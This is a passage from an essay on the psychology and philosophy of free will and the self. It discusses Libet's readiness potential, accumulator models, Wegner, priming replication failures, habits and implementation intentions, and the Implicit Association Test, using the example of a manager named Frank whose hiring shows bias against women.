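In the early 1980s the neurophysiologist Benjamin Libet asked people to flex a finger or wrist whenever they felt like it, without planning the moment in advance. They watched a spot moving round a clock face, and after each movement they said where the spot had been when they first felt the urge to move. Electrodes on the scalp recorded the readiness potential, a slow change in voltage over the top of the head that can begin a second or more before a voluntary movement. Individual recordings are noisy, so researchers align many of them at the moment of movement and average them.

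People reported feeling the urge roughly a fifth of a second before they moved, but the readiness potential had started earlier. *Stoicism, mindfulness, and the brain* puts the gap at about 350 milliseconds, and *Decoding time from space* at 300 or more. Libet concluded that the brain starts voluntary acts unconsciously. He did not think this abolished free will, because a person who becomes aware of an urge can still veto the movement.

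Later work seemed to widen the gap. Scientific American's *Free Will Is Only an Illusion if You Are, Too* mentions a 2008 study that found some information in the brain about a decision up to 10 seconds before it was made. But the researchers could use that information to predict which of two buttons someone would press with only about 60 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

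Urges are hard to time, and *Timing and awareness of movement decisions* shows that the published times vary widely for both felt intentions and the brain signals that precede them. *The performance of mind* raises the more basic objection that Libet's participants had consciously decided to move their fingers when they agreed to do the task. They had left only the exact moment open, and Libet had told them not to plan it. If something other than conscious planning settled the moment, they were following his instructions.

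### A rise without an early decision

Libet assumed that the readiness potential begins when the brain decides to move. Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012), in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*, showed that the same rise could appear without any decision at that point. In their model, activity in the brain's movement areas fluctuates all the time, and a movement begins when the activity happens to cross a threshold. A computer simulation updates the level of activity, x, in tiny steps:

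Δx = (I − kx)Δt + cξ√Δt

Here Δt is the length of a step, a thousandth of a second. I is a small constant push towards moving, which reflects the participants' knowledge that they have to move at some point. The term kx is a leak that drains activity faster the higher it gets. The last term is noise, where ξ is a new random number at each step, as likely to be negative as positive, and c sets the size of the fluctuations.

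With c fixed at 0.1, Schurger and colleagues found that I = 0.11, k = 0.5 and a threshold of 0.298 best matched how long people waited before moving. Without noise, activity would rise until the leak cancelled the push, then level off at I/k = 0.22. It would never reach the threshold, so nobody would move. The noise makes activity wander around 0.22 with a standard deviation of c/√(2k) = 0.1. The threshold is only 0.078 higher, so activity usually crosses it before long.

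Fluctuations in the model fade over a couple of seconds, so if activity is high now, it was probably fairly high a moment ago. Suppose the simulation has been running for a while, and we pick out every moment when activity stands at 0.298. The average level s seconds before those moments is

0.22 + 0.078e^(−0.5s)

This gives 0.249 two seconds before, 0.267 one second before and 0.281 half a second before. The average rises smoothly to the threshold even though the simulation contains no decision that starts the rise. If the simulation continued without a movement, the average would then fall along the same curve in reverse. The ramp appears because we selected moments when activity was high and then looked back. Experimenters do the same when they line up recordings at the moment of movement. The full model produces a steeper final rise because it counts only the first crossing in each trial,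 so activity must have been below the threshold until then.

River levels behave similarly. If a town averaged the levels on the days before each flood, it would find a steady rise, since very high water usually follows fairly high water. But the river also often rises and falls again without flooding, and the average leaves out those rises.

Schurger and colleagues repeated Libet's task with 16 people, 14 of whom showed a readiness potential. The model values they had chosen to match the waiting times also closely reproduced the shape of the readiness potential. They then played clicks at random times and asked participants to press the button as soon as they heard one. If activity fluctuates constantly, some clicks should come when it is already near the threshold, and people should respond faster to those. The fastest third of responses did follow a stronger drift in voltage than the slowest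 third. The drift began well before the click, and participants could not have been preparing for it because the clicks were unpredictable.

On this account, the decision to move now occurs when activity crosses the threshold, about 150 milliseconds before the button press. Participants reported feeling the urge 152 milliseconds before the press, so the gap between decision and awareness that troubled people after Libet may not exist. Schurger and colleagues caution that their results support a possible explanation of the readiness potential but do not prove it.

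### Is the moment really random?

Bogler, Grujičić and Haynes (2023), in *Clarifying the nature of stochastic fluctuations and accumulation processes in spontaneous movements*, point out that nobody has measured the fluctuations directly, and they think commentators have exaggerated the role of noise. When they added up the model's inputs before a threshold crossing, the constant push contributed 0.7 on average, while the noise contributed about zero because its ups and downs cancelled out. The noise still explains why a person moves at one moment rather than another, but the push is mainly what brings activity near the threshold. The push represents the participant's understanding that the task requires a movement, so in a sense the larger contribution comes from something the participant consciously agreed to.

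Bogler and colleagues also describe a rival model in which activity rises in a straight line at a speed set randomly when the trial begins. There is no noise during the trial, so the moment of movement is settled from the start. Yet the model fits the waiting times and the readiness potential well, and it also predicts faster responses to clicks that come when activity is high.

Gavenas, Schurger and Maoz (2025), in *Probing for intentions*, tried to tell the models apart. Participants waited about three seconds and then pressed a key whenever they liked, unless a tone sounded first. If it did, they had to hold still and say whether they had been preparing to move. If the readiness potential reflects a decision already made, it should have been stronger before the tones when people said they had been preparing, but in the 20 people analysed it was not. The data were about 11 times as likely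 if there was no difference as if there was one.

Earlier studies had found a difference, possibly because they included trials on which people were about to move and could no longer stop. When Gavenas and colleagues mixed such trials with the "yes" answers, they found the difference too. Of the models they tried, only one with constant fluctuation matched the results, and only with the extra assumption that people answered based on their brain activity just after the tone. The result therefore favours Schurger's account but doesn't settle the matter.

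Other evidence suggests that both preparation and random noise may contribute to self-initiated actions. In *Precursor processes of human self-initiated action*, Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues (2018) let people skip ahead while they waited for a target to appear. Before skips that people chose for themselves, brain activity became more similar from one trial to the next, which points to a consistent process of preparation.

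### Choices that matter

When to flex a finger in a laboratory matters less to people than whom to hire. *Neural precursors of decisions that matter* (Maoz, Yaffe and colleagues, 2019) compared choices with and without consequences. Eighteen people saw the names of two charities at a time and pressed a key with their left or right hand. In some blocks of trials, they chose which charity might receive $1,000. In others, each charity would get $500 whichever key they pressed.

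When the choice mattered, people took 2.3 seconds on average and picked the charity they had earlier rated higher 91 per cent of the time. When it did not, they took one second and their choices matched their ratings about half the time. The readiness potential appeared clearly before the arbitrary choices but was absent or at least much weaker before the meaningful ones. Maoz and colleagues conclude that findings about arbitrary movements do not apply to decisions people make for reasons. They do not claim to have shown that consciousness plays a larger part in meaningful decisions.

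Later work has not supported the contrast. *A multi-measurement study of the relation between deliberation and volition* (2025), by Pech, Caspar, Maoz and colleagues, tested 50 people who chose between options by squeezing a handgrip. Only some of the choices earned them money. This time the readiness potential was somewhat stronger before the choices that earned money, though the evidence was modest. The paper also lists three studies that found no significant difference, including one that compared bungee jumps from 192 metres with jumps from one metre. Those studies were small and could have missed a difference.

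The tasks differed in many ways. For example, Maoz's participants pressed a key as soon as they had decided, while Pech's had to wait at least a second. But if the readiness potential can be stronger, weaker or unchanged when a decision matters, its presence is poor evidence that the brain has decided something without the person's awareness.

More recently, researchers have looked for signals that track how the choice itself forms. In *Tracing the neural trajectories of evidence accumulation and motor preparation processes*, Fong, Garrett and colleagues (2026) had 49 adults pick balloons for a party. Participants chose between two colours for some balloons and had to accept a single colour for others. In both cases they pressed the same key as soon as they had decided, so the movement could not reveal the choice. Two brain signals built up to a fixed level before the key press, rising faster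 when people decided faster, and the pattern was much the same whether or not people had a choice.

If that is right, a free choice forms gradually, through the same kind of process as a simple judgement about colour. This is a problem for the view that a choice is a sudden act of will that starts everything off. It is less of a problem for the idea that people make their own choices, because the process can draw on their preferences. A woman who picks the blue balloon because she likes blue has chosen it, even if the choice took half a second to form.

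### Wegner and the feeling of willing

The psychologist Daniel Wegner went further than Libet in *The Illusion of Conscious Will* (2002). He argued that the feeling of having willed an act is an inference, not a direct perception of the will. People infer that they caused an action when a thought about it came just beforehand, the thought matches the action, and no other cause is obvious. In Wegner's view, unconscious processes may produce both the thought and the action, and the person would still feel that the thought had caused the action.

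His main experiment, which he published with Thalia Wheatley in *Apparent Mental Causation* (1999), used a setup like a Ouija board. Two people rested their fingers on a small board attached to a computer mouse and together moved a pointer over a picture of many small objects. About every 30 seconds they stopped, and each rated how much they had intended the stop, from 0 to 100. One of them was secretly working with the experimenters. On some trials this person forced the pointer to stop on a particular object, such as a swan, and the real participant heard the word "swan" through headphones before or after the stop. Participants rated these stops as more intended when they heard the word one or five seconds before the stop than when they heard it 30 seconds before or one second after.

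So a well-timed thought can make people feel more responsible for something another person did. This fits the findings on split-brain patients and on people who explained choices they had not made, since in all these cases people work out what they did from the evidence they have.

But it does not follow that conscious thoughts never cause actions. The feeling of willing may be an inference that is generally correct, like our judgments of distance, which rely on cues that painters can exploit but are usually about right. Wegner and Wheatley chose a task in which it was hard to tell who was moving the pointer, and they planted a misleading thought. In daily life, when someone thinks of closing a window and then closes it, usually no one else is involved.

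Wegner could answer that the everyday cases are in dispute because we cannot see whether the thought of closing the window caused the action. The philosopher Alfred Mele replied that we can test this by asking only some people to form a conscious intention and seeing whether they act differently from the rest. Psychologists have done this many times, as the studies of planning below show.

### Unnoticed cues

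If conscious intentions do not control behaviour, something else must. John Bargh proposed that cues in the environment set off people's goals and habits without their noticing. *The Unconscious Mind* makes the strong claim that unconscious processes are no less flexible, deliberative or controlling than conscious ones, and that action comes before reflection both in evolution and in a child's development.

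The most famous support came from a 1996 paper by Bargh, Mark Chen and Lara Burrows, which also contained the study of rudeness and interruption that Caruso cites. Thirty students made sentences out of scrambled words. For half of them, the words included some that Americans associate with old age, such as "Florida" and "wrinkle". An assistant in the corridor then used a hidden stopwatch to time each student walking about 10 metres. Those who had seen the words about old age took 8.3 seconds on average, and the others took 7.3. A second group of 30 gave almost the same result.

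In *Behavioral Priming* (2012), Stéphane Doyen and colleagues in Belgium repeated the study with 120 people and timed them with infrared beams instead of a stopwatch. The words did not affect how fast people walked. In a second experiment with 50 people, the researchers led some experimenters to expect that the words would slow people down and others to expect the opposite. Participants who had seen the words walked more slowly only when the experimenter expected them to. The experimenters had probably influenced them, perhaps through tone or manner.

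In *‘I am certain psychology will see many more train wrecks’*, Sutton (2024) interviewed the historian Ruth Leys about the aftermath. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had praised the walking study in a 2011 bestseller. After the failed replication, he warned researchers that he saw "a train wreck looming" unless they checked their results. Ten years later he concluded that the field was effectively dead.

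Larger studies have mostly supported him. In one, 23 laboratories tested whether 4,493 people would do better on a trivia quiz after thinking about professors than after thinking about football hooligans. The original study had reported a difference of 13 percentage points, but the larger study found a difference of 0.14 points. Erik Mac Giolla and colleagues collected 70 close replications from across the field in *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies* (2022). None of the 52 by independent teams found a significant effect in the original direction, and their average effect was almost exactly zero. Of the 18 that involved an original author, 12 succeeded.

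The original researchers may be better at running the procedure, or they may, like Doyen's experimenters, pass on their expectations. Either way, an effect that only its discoverers can produce is unlikely to control everyday behavior.

The evidence for priming looks stronger if we include all published studies. *Priming Behavior* (2023), a meta-analysis of 351 studies by Wenhao Dai and colleagues, found an average effect of 0.37 standard deviations, which remained after statistical corrections for unpublished failures. But these corrections depend on assumptions about which results went unpublished, so replications planned in advance deserve more trust. The clearly established effects are more modest. Reading "doctor" makes people quicker to recognise "nurse", for instance, and masked words can slightly speed up simple responses.

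Dai and colleagues also found that cues for a behaviour had less effect when the behaviour mattered less to people. If such cues do work, they may work partly through what a person already wants. The influence would then operate without his awareness but still through his values. King and Carruthers made a similar argument about attention.

### Habits and wandering thoughts

Other limits on conscious control are better established, and most are familiar. In a 2002 diary study by Wendy Wood and colleagues, students recorded once an hour what they were doing and thinking. About 43 per cent of their actions were things they did almost every day, usually in the same place, and often while thinking about something else.

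In *How Habitual Is Everyday Life?* (2025), Amanda Rebar and colleagues asked 105 people six times a day for a week what they were doing. Habit had prompted about 65 per cent of the actions people reported, but about 76 per cent matched their intentions, and 46 per cent were both habitual and intended. So a habit often lets people do what they intend without having to decide again. These figures depend on people's own judgement of what prompted their actions, which could easily be wrong, though they can better judge whether they wanted to do them.

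People have less control over what comes into their minds. In Wegner's best-known experiments on thought suppression, participants tried for five minutes not to think of a white bear and rang a bell whenever they thought of one. They rang it more than once a minute. When they were later allowed to think of the bear, they thought of it more than people who had not tried to suppress the thought.

A meta-analysis of 31 studies of this kind, *Ironic Effects of Thought Suppression* (2020) by Deming Wang and colleagues, confirmed that suppressed thoughts tend to return afterwards. While people were still trying to suppress a thought, the effort made it more frequent only if they also had to keep something else in mind, such as a long number. A person without such a task can therefore suppress a thought for a while, but it usually returns later.

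Attention also drifts when people aren't trying to suppress anything. For *A Wandering Mind Is an Unhappy Mind* (2010), Matthew Killingsworth and Daniel Gilbert used a phone app to ask 2,250 adults at random moments whether they were thinking about something other than what they were doing. People said yes 47 per cent of the time. But Paul Seli and colleagues found in 2018 that the estimate could range from about 10 to 60 per cent, depending on which answers people could choose from and how researchers interpreted them. People also let their minds wander on purpose, for instance while washing up.

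### Plans that change behaviour

There is good evidence, however, that making a conscious plan changes what people do. Peter Gollwitzer and other psychologists have studied "if-then" plans, which name a situation and what the person will do in it, such as "If I finish breakfast, then I will take my tablet." In a typical experiment, all participants have the same goal, but only some, chosen at random, also make an if-then plan. A 2024 review by Paschal Sheeran and colleagues covered 642 tests and found average benefits of 0.27 to 0.66 standard deviations, depending on the kind of outcome.

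Effects outside the laboratory can be smaller. Katherine Milkman and colleagues (2011) studied 3,272 employees of an American company that offered free flu vaccinations at work. Of those who received only the clinic times, 33.1 per cent got vaccinated. The rate was 4.2 percentage points higher among those whose letter also invited them to write down a date and time. The gain was modest, but it came from a line or two on paper and involved a real decision.

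To make the plan, people had to understand the instruction and think about their own week, and those who did so behaved differently. That is about as much evidence as we could ask for that an intention matters. Wegner's defenders might still say that the conscious thought had no effect even here, and that unconscious processes accompanying it changed the behavior. The experiments cannot rule this out, because no one can give people a conscious plan while leaving everything else in their brains unchanged, but the same could be said of any mental cause.

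Gollwitzer's explanation of how the plans work makes the contrast between conscious and automatic action less sharp. Once someone has planned to take her tablet after breakfast, finishing breakfast reminds her of the tablet, and she takes it without deliberating. She has used conscious thought to set up an automatic response. Libet's participants did something similar when they agreed to move at some point but didn't plan when.

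### From "I can't control it" to "It isn't me"

People often disown what they cannot control. Frank might say that his distrust of women's work is not part of him because he never decided to have it and cannot stop it at will. He would be assuming that a state belongs to a person only if that person can acquire it or get rid of it by deciding to.

If only what we consciously choose belonged to us, very little would. To choose my next thought before it occurs to me, I would already have to be thinking it. I can choose a subject, such as what to cook tonight, but then I have to wait for something to come to mind. Beliefs are no easier to choose. If someone offered a fortune to anyone who could sincerely believe that oranges are green, people might claim to believe it or try hypnosis, but they could not simply start believing it. Nor does a father decide each morning to love his daughter, and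 if he could stop at will, we might doubt that he had ever loved her.

The states people most readily call their own include conscious thoughts, beliefs and loves that they do not directly control. So lack of direct control cannot exclude a process from the self, whether the process is conscious or not.

Frank could appeal to a weaker kind of control. A person can't change a belief at will, but it normally changes when he learns something that counts against it. Someone who thinks the train leaves at nine will stop thinking so when she sees a different time on the timetable. The philosopher Angela Smith holds a broadly similar view, that an attitude is ours if it reflects what we judge to be valuable, whether or not we chose it. This would exclude from the self the impression that one line is longer than another when it persists after we have measured them. It would probably not exclude all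 of Frank's distrust, which might weaken if he worked for years under an excellent female manager. The view also doesn't fit love very well, since the father would not love his daughter less if he learned that the neighbour's child was kinder.

Control can also be assessed over a longer period than a single instant. *Stoicism, mindfulness, and the brain* defends a conception of freedom as a process that unfolds over time. In *The Responsible Self in the Face of Situationist and Automaticity Challenges*, Su applies a similar idea to an invented employee, Jack, who firmly believes in being polite at work but snaps at a colleague under stress without meaning to. Drawing on Sripada's account of cares, Su thinks the rudeness expresses how much Jack cares about meeting deadlines.

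Su suggests that Jack's concern for deadlines is more fundamental to him than his belief in politeness, at least under stress. But his concern for deadlines may override that belief under pressure without being more fundamental. Su is right, though, that Jack has ways to change. He could plan that if Amy interrupts him when he is busy, he will put down what he is doing and look at her before he answers. With enough practice, he might no longer need the plan. He could also ask her to email her questions on deadline days.

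Much of what people call self-control happens before the moment of action. A man who wants to read in the evenings leaves his phone in another room so that he doesn't have to resist it. A pianist cannot direct each finger during a fast passage, but over many years she has shaped how her fingers move. If we consider only what she controls while playing, we miss nearly everything she has done to make the playing hers.

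Long-term control is therefore a better criterion than direct control. It explains why a skill or cultivated habit seems to belong to a person even though it runs without supervision. It also explains why we might expect more of Frank once he has seen his hiring record. He cannot stop the doubt from arising when he reads a woman's report, but he can ask a colleague to remove the names.

Conscious control does not mark the boundary of the self. People can lower their blood pressure over several months by exercising, but blood pressure is not part of the mind, let alone character. Conversely, some of the most important facts about people resist every effort to change them. A widow may do everything her friends suggest and still grieve for 30 years. Her grief belongs to her because it touches so much of her life, and being able to end it sooner would not have made it more hers.

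A further difficulty is that control through surroundings often limits a process's effects without changing the process itself. If a colleague removes the names from applications, Frank's bias can no longer affect which applicants he invites to interview, but he may distrust women's work as much as ever. He has gained control over his hiring but not over his attitude. Long-term control is therefore a good guide to what people can fairly ask of him, but a poor one to whether the attitude is his. The integration test is a better guide to that, because it is based on how closely the attitude is connected to the rest of what he believes and wants.

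Still, we can learn something about a person from how he uses the control he has. Suppose Frank is shaken by the record and has the names removed from every later application, even though this takes time and leads to a few arguments. His belief in equality evidently has some influence on him. If he agrees that the record looks bad but changes nothing, his colleagues will have reason to think that the bias doesn't bother him much.

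## Whether non-conscious attitudes express what a person values

Frank's hiring record shows that he favours men, but not what in his mind leads him to do so. Psychologists have tried to measure attitudes like his with tasks that people do too quickly to consider their answers. If these tasks reveal a lasting attitude connected with the rest of his outlook, we have good reason to count his bias as part of him. The case is much weaker if they mostly detect noise, or stereotypes that everyone around him knows.

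### From reaction times to a score

The most widely used of these tasks is the Implicit Association Test, or IAT, which Anthony Greenwald and colleagues introduced in 1998. In the version closest to Frank's case, names such as "Michelle" and words such as "business" appear one at a time on a screen, and he sorts each as fast as he can by pressing a left or right key. In one block of trials, he presses the left key for male names and career words, and the right key for female names and family words. In another, male names share a key with family words, and female names with career words. If Frank associates men with careers and women with family, he should find the first block easier.

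Rahmani Azad, Goedderz and Hahn (2022), in *Self-Awareness and Stereotypes*, calculated scores with a formula that amounts to

D = (M₂ − M₁) / s

where M₁ is the mean time in the block that fits the stereotype and M₂ is the mean time in the block that goes against it. The pooled standard deviation, s, measures how much single responses vary within the blocks. Suppose Frank produced these times, in milliseconds:

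| | Times | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| **Male with career, female with family** | 500, 620, 580, 1000, 700 | 680 |
| **Male with family, female with career** | 560, 1060, 640, 900, 640 | 760 |

Here s is about 202, so D = 80 / 202 ≈ 0.40. Dividing by s keeps people who are slow and erratic at everything from getting high scores for that reason alone. A score of zero would mean Frank was equally fast in both blocks. The 86 people in Rahmani Azad and colleagues' study, nearly all students in Germany, averaged 0.33 on the test of career and family, which researchers conventionally call a slight to moderate association.

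Real blocks are longer than five trials. Theirs had 40, but chance still has a large effect on one person's score. If each response varies independently, the standard error of D is roughly √(1/40 + 1/40) ≈ 0.22. Frank could score 0.2 in the morning and 0.6 after lunch without any change in his attitude.

The same score can also have different causes. For example, older people tend to show more racial bias on the IAT than younger people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that older people may have stronger racial preferences, or may be worse at overriding an automatic response.

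### Stability and context

Bertram Gawronski and colleagues (2017) tested people twice, one to two months apart, on their attitudes to race, politics and themselves. Scores on implicit measures correlated at 0.54 between the two occasions, compared with 0.75 for answers to questionnaires. We can turn these correlations into something easier to picture. If scores follow a normal distribution and we pick two people at random, the chance that the one who scores higher the first time also scores higher the second time is

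1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

This comes to 68 per cent for the implicit measures and 77 per cent for the questionnaires, where chance is 50 per cent.

Some of the instability is measurement error. When Rahmani Azad and colleagues compared random halves of the trials in their test of career and family, they found a reliability of 0.70. If the implicit measures in the 2017 study were about as reliable, the underlying attitudes would correlate at roughly 0.54 / 0.70 ≈ 0.77 over a month or two. (Questionnaires contain error too, so a similar correction would raise their correlation.) Noise therefore explains much of the change in people's scores but probably not all of it. Someone may also react differently to pictures of female leaders after watching a documentary about one.

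Psychologists adopted implicit measures partly because they expected them to be harder to influence than questionnaires, on which people can lie. Corneille and Gawronski (2024), in *Self-reports are better measurement instruments than implicit measures*, argue that this expectation was mistaken. Their criticism comes from within the field, since Gawronski helped develop one of the leading theories of implicit attitudes. As the psychologist Michael Inzlicht explains in an essay on their article, people can fake IAT scores, and the scores can also shift with the experimenter's race or when people take the test in public instead of in private.

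Jost (2019), in *The IAT Is Dead, Long Live the IAT*, replies that attitudes are sensitive to context by nature, so a good measure of them should be too. This is a reasonable defence of the test, but it implies that a single score is less informative about the person. To learn whether Frank has a lasting disposition, we would have to test him repeatedly in similar conditions. For twenty years, he might distrust women's work whenever he is under pressure, but only then.

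### Stated attitudes and behaviour

Scores also tend to differ from what people say about themselves. *A meta-analysis on the correlation between the implicit association test* (2005), which covered 126 studies, found an average correlation of only 0.24 with self-reports. People may have a hidden attitude as well as the one they admit to, or they may be concealing their attitude on the questionnaire or thinking of different information when they have time to reflect. Two imperfect measures of a single attitude would also correlate weakly. Replication Index's *Is the Implicit Association Test Too Big To Fail?* (2025) reports that once researchers allow for error and differences between methods, a model with one attitude often fits the data at least as well as a model with two.

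Whether the scores predict behaviour matters more for Frank's case. An early review of 122 research reports, *Understanding and Using the Implicit Association Test*, found an average correlation of 0.27 between IAT scores and behaviour, judgements and bodily reactions. The average for self-reports was 0.36, though the IAT was better than self-reports at predicting behaviour between Black and White people. Kurdi, Seitchik and colleagues (2018) later found that the average correlation varied greatly with study design, from 0.02 in studies with the least suitable designs to 0.37 in those with the most suitable, such as studies that measured a behaviour closely matched to the attitude.

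The largest synthesis so far is by Phipps, Hagger and Hamilton (2025), in *Relative effects of implicit and explicit attitudes on behavior*. Across 1,108 studies, they found that implicit attitudes had a small independent effect on behaviour and explicit attitudes had a larger one. They found little sign of the pattern many psychologists would expect, in which implicit attitudes matter most when people have little conscious control over what they do. They found few other systematic differences, although the results varied a great deal between studies for reasons they could not identify.

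In *On the relationship between indirect measures of Black versus White racial attitudes* (2026), researchers who disagreed about implicit measures designed a test together. They gave 2,114 White Americans several implicit measures, questionnaires about race, and laboratory tasks that gave participants a chance to discriminate. After correcting for measurement error, they found that self-reports explained about 45 per cent of the differences in discrimination, and implicit measures explained about another 2.5 per cent. They found some evidence that implicit measures predicted discrimination better among people with weak self-control or little motivation to control prejudice.

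A share of 2.5 per cent corresponds to a correlation of about 0.16. By the formula above, if two people gave the same answers on the questionnaires, the one with the higher implicit score would have about a 55 per cent chance of also having discriminated more. An effect of this size could matter to a company that makes thousands of hiring decisions, but we can learn very little from it about one employer. The study also concerned race, not gender, and the collaborators agree that the next step is to test whether the results hold in organisations where people have to answer for their decisions.

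If implicit attitudes cause behaviour, changing them should change what people do. Patrick Forscher and colleagues (2019) combined 492 studies of procedures meant to change implicit measures. Many procedures shifted scores slightly, but the shifts did not account for any changes in behaviour. Calvin Lai and colleagues (2016) tried nine procedures on 6,321 people. All nine immediately reduced the average preference for White over Black faces, but none still had an effect a few hours to a few days later.

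Weak measures of behaviour could hide a real effect, and a brief exercise may change how people perform on the test without changing the attitude behind it, just as holding a thermometer raises its reading without warming the room. Either way, if Frank's score fell after a training course, his colleagues would have little reason to expect him to hire more women.

### Are implicit attitudes unconscious?

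Greenwald and Mahzarin Banaji originally defined implicit attitudes partly as ones that people cannot identify through introspection. In 2014, Adam Hahn and colleagues tested this by explaining the IAT to people and asking them to predict their results on five tests about different social groups. They mainly measured the correlation between each person's predicted and actual results across the five tests, which is high if someone shows the most bias on the tests where she expected to.

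*Awareness of Implicit Attitudes Revisited* (Goedderz, Rahmani Azad and Hahn, 2024) combined 17 replications by Hahn's group. The average correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.56 after correction, or 0.61 in laboratory studies and 0.37 in online ones. The study of gender stereotypes in Germany found a similar correlation, 0.63. Participants' predictions in that study also matched their own scores better than another participant's predictions did, so they were not relying only on common knowledge about stereotypes. This meets the standard Nisbett and Wilson set for self-knowledge.

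People are worse at judging how their bias compares with other people's. Gödderz (2023), in *Tell Me Your Biases*, notes that Hahn's participants on average thought they were less biased than the other participants, which cannot be true of the whole group. Word choice seems to be part of the problem. Goedderz and Hahn (2024), in *Awareness and Calibration*, found that people who would call a preference between two foods "moderate" or "strong" tended to call a comparable preference between social groups "mild". This may help explain why so many people are surprised by their results. Gödderz concludes that the reactions behind the scores are often preconscious, meaning people can report them but seldom pay attention to them.

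But an accurate prediction need not come from introspection. A man who knows that he likes one group more than another could infer his score from that. Adam Morris and Benedek Kurdi had extended Hahn's finding to other kinds of attitude, but those studies, like Hahn's, used subjects people already knew a good deal about. *Awareness of implicit attitudes reexamined* removed this source of information in eight experiments with 6,794 people. The researchers gave participants new attitudes, using information designed to shift implicit and explicit attitudes in opposite directions. On average, people's predictions then followed their explicit attitudes. The association between predictions and implicit scores was 0.38 among people whose two attitudes agreed and 0.11 among those whose attitudes conflicted. The researchers conclude that implicit attitudes are largely unconscious and that people mostly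 infer them.

Gödderz thinks awareness of a reaction depends on its strength as well as on attention. A reaction acquired a few minutes earlier in an experiment may therefore be too faint to notice, and a lifelong unease might be easier to detect. But the experiments do show that Hahn's results, though impressive, can't establish that people introspect their implicit attitudes. They also give reason to doubt that Frank could detect his bias. It conflicts with his stated belief, so he resembles the participants who predicted poorly.

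*Implicit attitudes and awareness* suggests that the findings can be reconciled if implicit and explicit attitudes differ in how people are aware of them, rather than in whether they are aware of them. Frank might know about his unease with women in senior posts only from evidence, as he knows that he snores. He could then report the unease but perhaps not its influence on a particular decision, and asking people to predict their IAT scores doesn't test whether they are aware of such influence. Gawronski made a similar point to Inzlicht, that people may well behave in biased ways without knowing it even if the IAT is a poor way to study this.

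### Association or belief?

The simplest account of an IAT score is that it reveals an association. The idea of a woman in charge brings up a feeling of doubt in Frank, much as "salt" brings up "pepper", without his having to believe anything about women. The philosopher Tamar Gendler develops this idea with her concept of an "alief", a habitual bundle of an image, a feeling and an impulse to act. Frank's alief might combine the image of a female manager, unease, and an urge to check her figures again. If his bias is nothing more than this, it is more like a fear of harmless spiders than an opinion about women.

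Some evidence suggests that non-conscious attitudes don't express what a person values. In some experiments, people form the same implicit attitude from a statement and from its negation, as if they registered the words but not the "not". Aiden Gregg and colleagues (2006) taught people to like one invented tribe and dislike another, then told them that the descriptions had been swapped. People reversed their stated opinions, but their implicit attitudes hardly changed. Gurrola cites an experiment in which people had to decide quickly whether to "shoot" figures who might be armed. Black and White participants showed the same bias against Black figures, and the researchers inferred that knowing a stereotype was enough to produce the bias.

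The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum thinks that implicit attitudes are unconscious beliefs. In his view, people automatically believe whatever idea comes to mind, and rejecting it takes a further step. Someone who hears that women are bad at maths therefore believes it at once, and may go on believing it unconsciously after consciously rejecting it. Frank would then have two contradictory beliefs about women.

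Mandelbaum can point to cases where implicit attitudes respond to meaning. Thomas Mann and Melissa Ferguson (2015) told people about a man called Francis West who broke into his neighbours' houses and carried off "precious things". People formed a negative implicit attitude to him. They then learned that the houses were on fire and that the precious things were children, and their implicit attitude became positive. An association between West and burglary should not vanish so quickly, since he still broke into the houses in the new story. People seem to have understood that the new details made the break-ins a rescue.

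Even if Mandelbaum is right, the belief may not reveal much about Frank. If people believe every idea they come across, then everyone who has heard the stereotype believes it, including the women he turns down. The depth of his belief, in Arpaly and Schroeder's sense, would set Frank apart.

Levy takes a position between these two, calling implicit attitudes "patchy endorsements". They have enough structure to figure in some inferences, as the Francis West experiment suggests, but not in many others that a belief would support, as the negation experiments suggest. This account fits the mixed evidence better than either simpler account, partly because it makes fewer predictions. Levy concludes that Frank's bias is too poorly connected with his other attitudes to express his view of women. A defender of the whole self could accept this description and say that a patchy endorsement is partly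 Frank's, because connection comes in degrees.

Frank's bias also need not involve dislike. Gurrola describes a study in which science professors assessed identical job applications, some with a man's name and some with a woman's. They rated the woman as less competent and offered her a lower salary, but they also rated her as more likeable. Female professors were as biased as male ones. Frank may likewise be fond of the colleagues whose work he doubts, so his fondness is not evidence that he judges them fairly.

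### Disposition or situation?

Schwitzgebel treats an attitude as a pattern of dispositions, regardless of what is stored in Frank's head. A quick response on the IAT is a small part of that pattern, and Frank's hiring decisions are a much larger part. The philosopher Edouard Machery gives a similar account of likes and dislikes, and adds that the IAT measures one ingredient of an attitude and a questionnaire measures another. This would explain why different tests agree so poorly. Both accounts let us call Frank partly prejudiced.

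Critics object that a disposition of this sort summarises Frank's behaviour without explaining it. Saying he distrusts women's reports because he has a distrustful disposition towards women adds little. But this objection matters less for whether the disposition is part of Frank than it does for psychology. We call someone generous because of a long record of giving, without any theory of what produces it, and we still think of the generosity as theirs.

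Keith Payne and colleagues suggest that the bias may belong mainly to Frank's surroundings. They compare implicit bias to "the wave" in a stadium, where someone's seat and the wave's current position are better predictors of whether he is standing than his feelings about waves. Their theory, the "bias of crowds", is meant to explain several puzzling findings. An individual's score changes from month to month and predicts little about his behavior, yet average scores for regions or countries are very stable and strongly associated with discrimination and inequality there. Children also have nearly the same average scores as adults. *Implicit Bias as a Cognitive Manifestation of Systemic Racism* discusses implicit bias and systemic racism (policies and social structures that disadvantage some groups) as explanations of why discrimination has persisted while openly racist attitudes have declined.

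Averaging alone could account for much of the puzzle, as Paul Connor and Ellen Evers argued in 2020. The standard error of 0.22 calculated above makes one person's score very uncertain, but the error in the average of 1,000 people is only 0.22 / √1000 ≈ 0.007. Regional averages would therefore be stable even if bias were an ordinary trait of individuals that the IAT measures imprecisely.

The situational theory must also allow that the situation acts on something in Frank. Payne and colleagues say the situation makes certain ideas come to mind more easily. If Frank moved to a firm where half the directors were women, he might gradually stop doubting their reports, and this would be some reason to attribute the bias to his old office. But if he has spent thirty years in offices run by men, his expectations have had time to shape whom he trusts, promotes and asks for advice. His surroundings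 would then explain how he acquired the bias without showing that it isn't his, much as they would with his accent.

### What people count as the true self

Philosophers often appeal to what seems right to say about a case, for example that Huck Finn's lie shows what he is really like. George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe investigated such judgements in *Value Judgments and the True Self* (2014). In their first experiment, people were more likely to say that someone's behaviour reflected his true self when they thought the behaviour was morally good. In the second, participants' judgements depended on their own values, so liberals and conservatives disagreed about which changes in a person brought out his true self.

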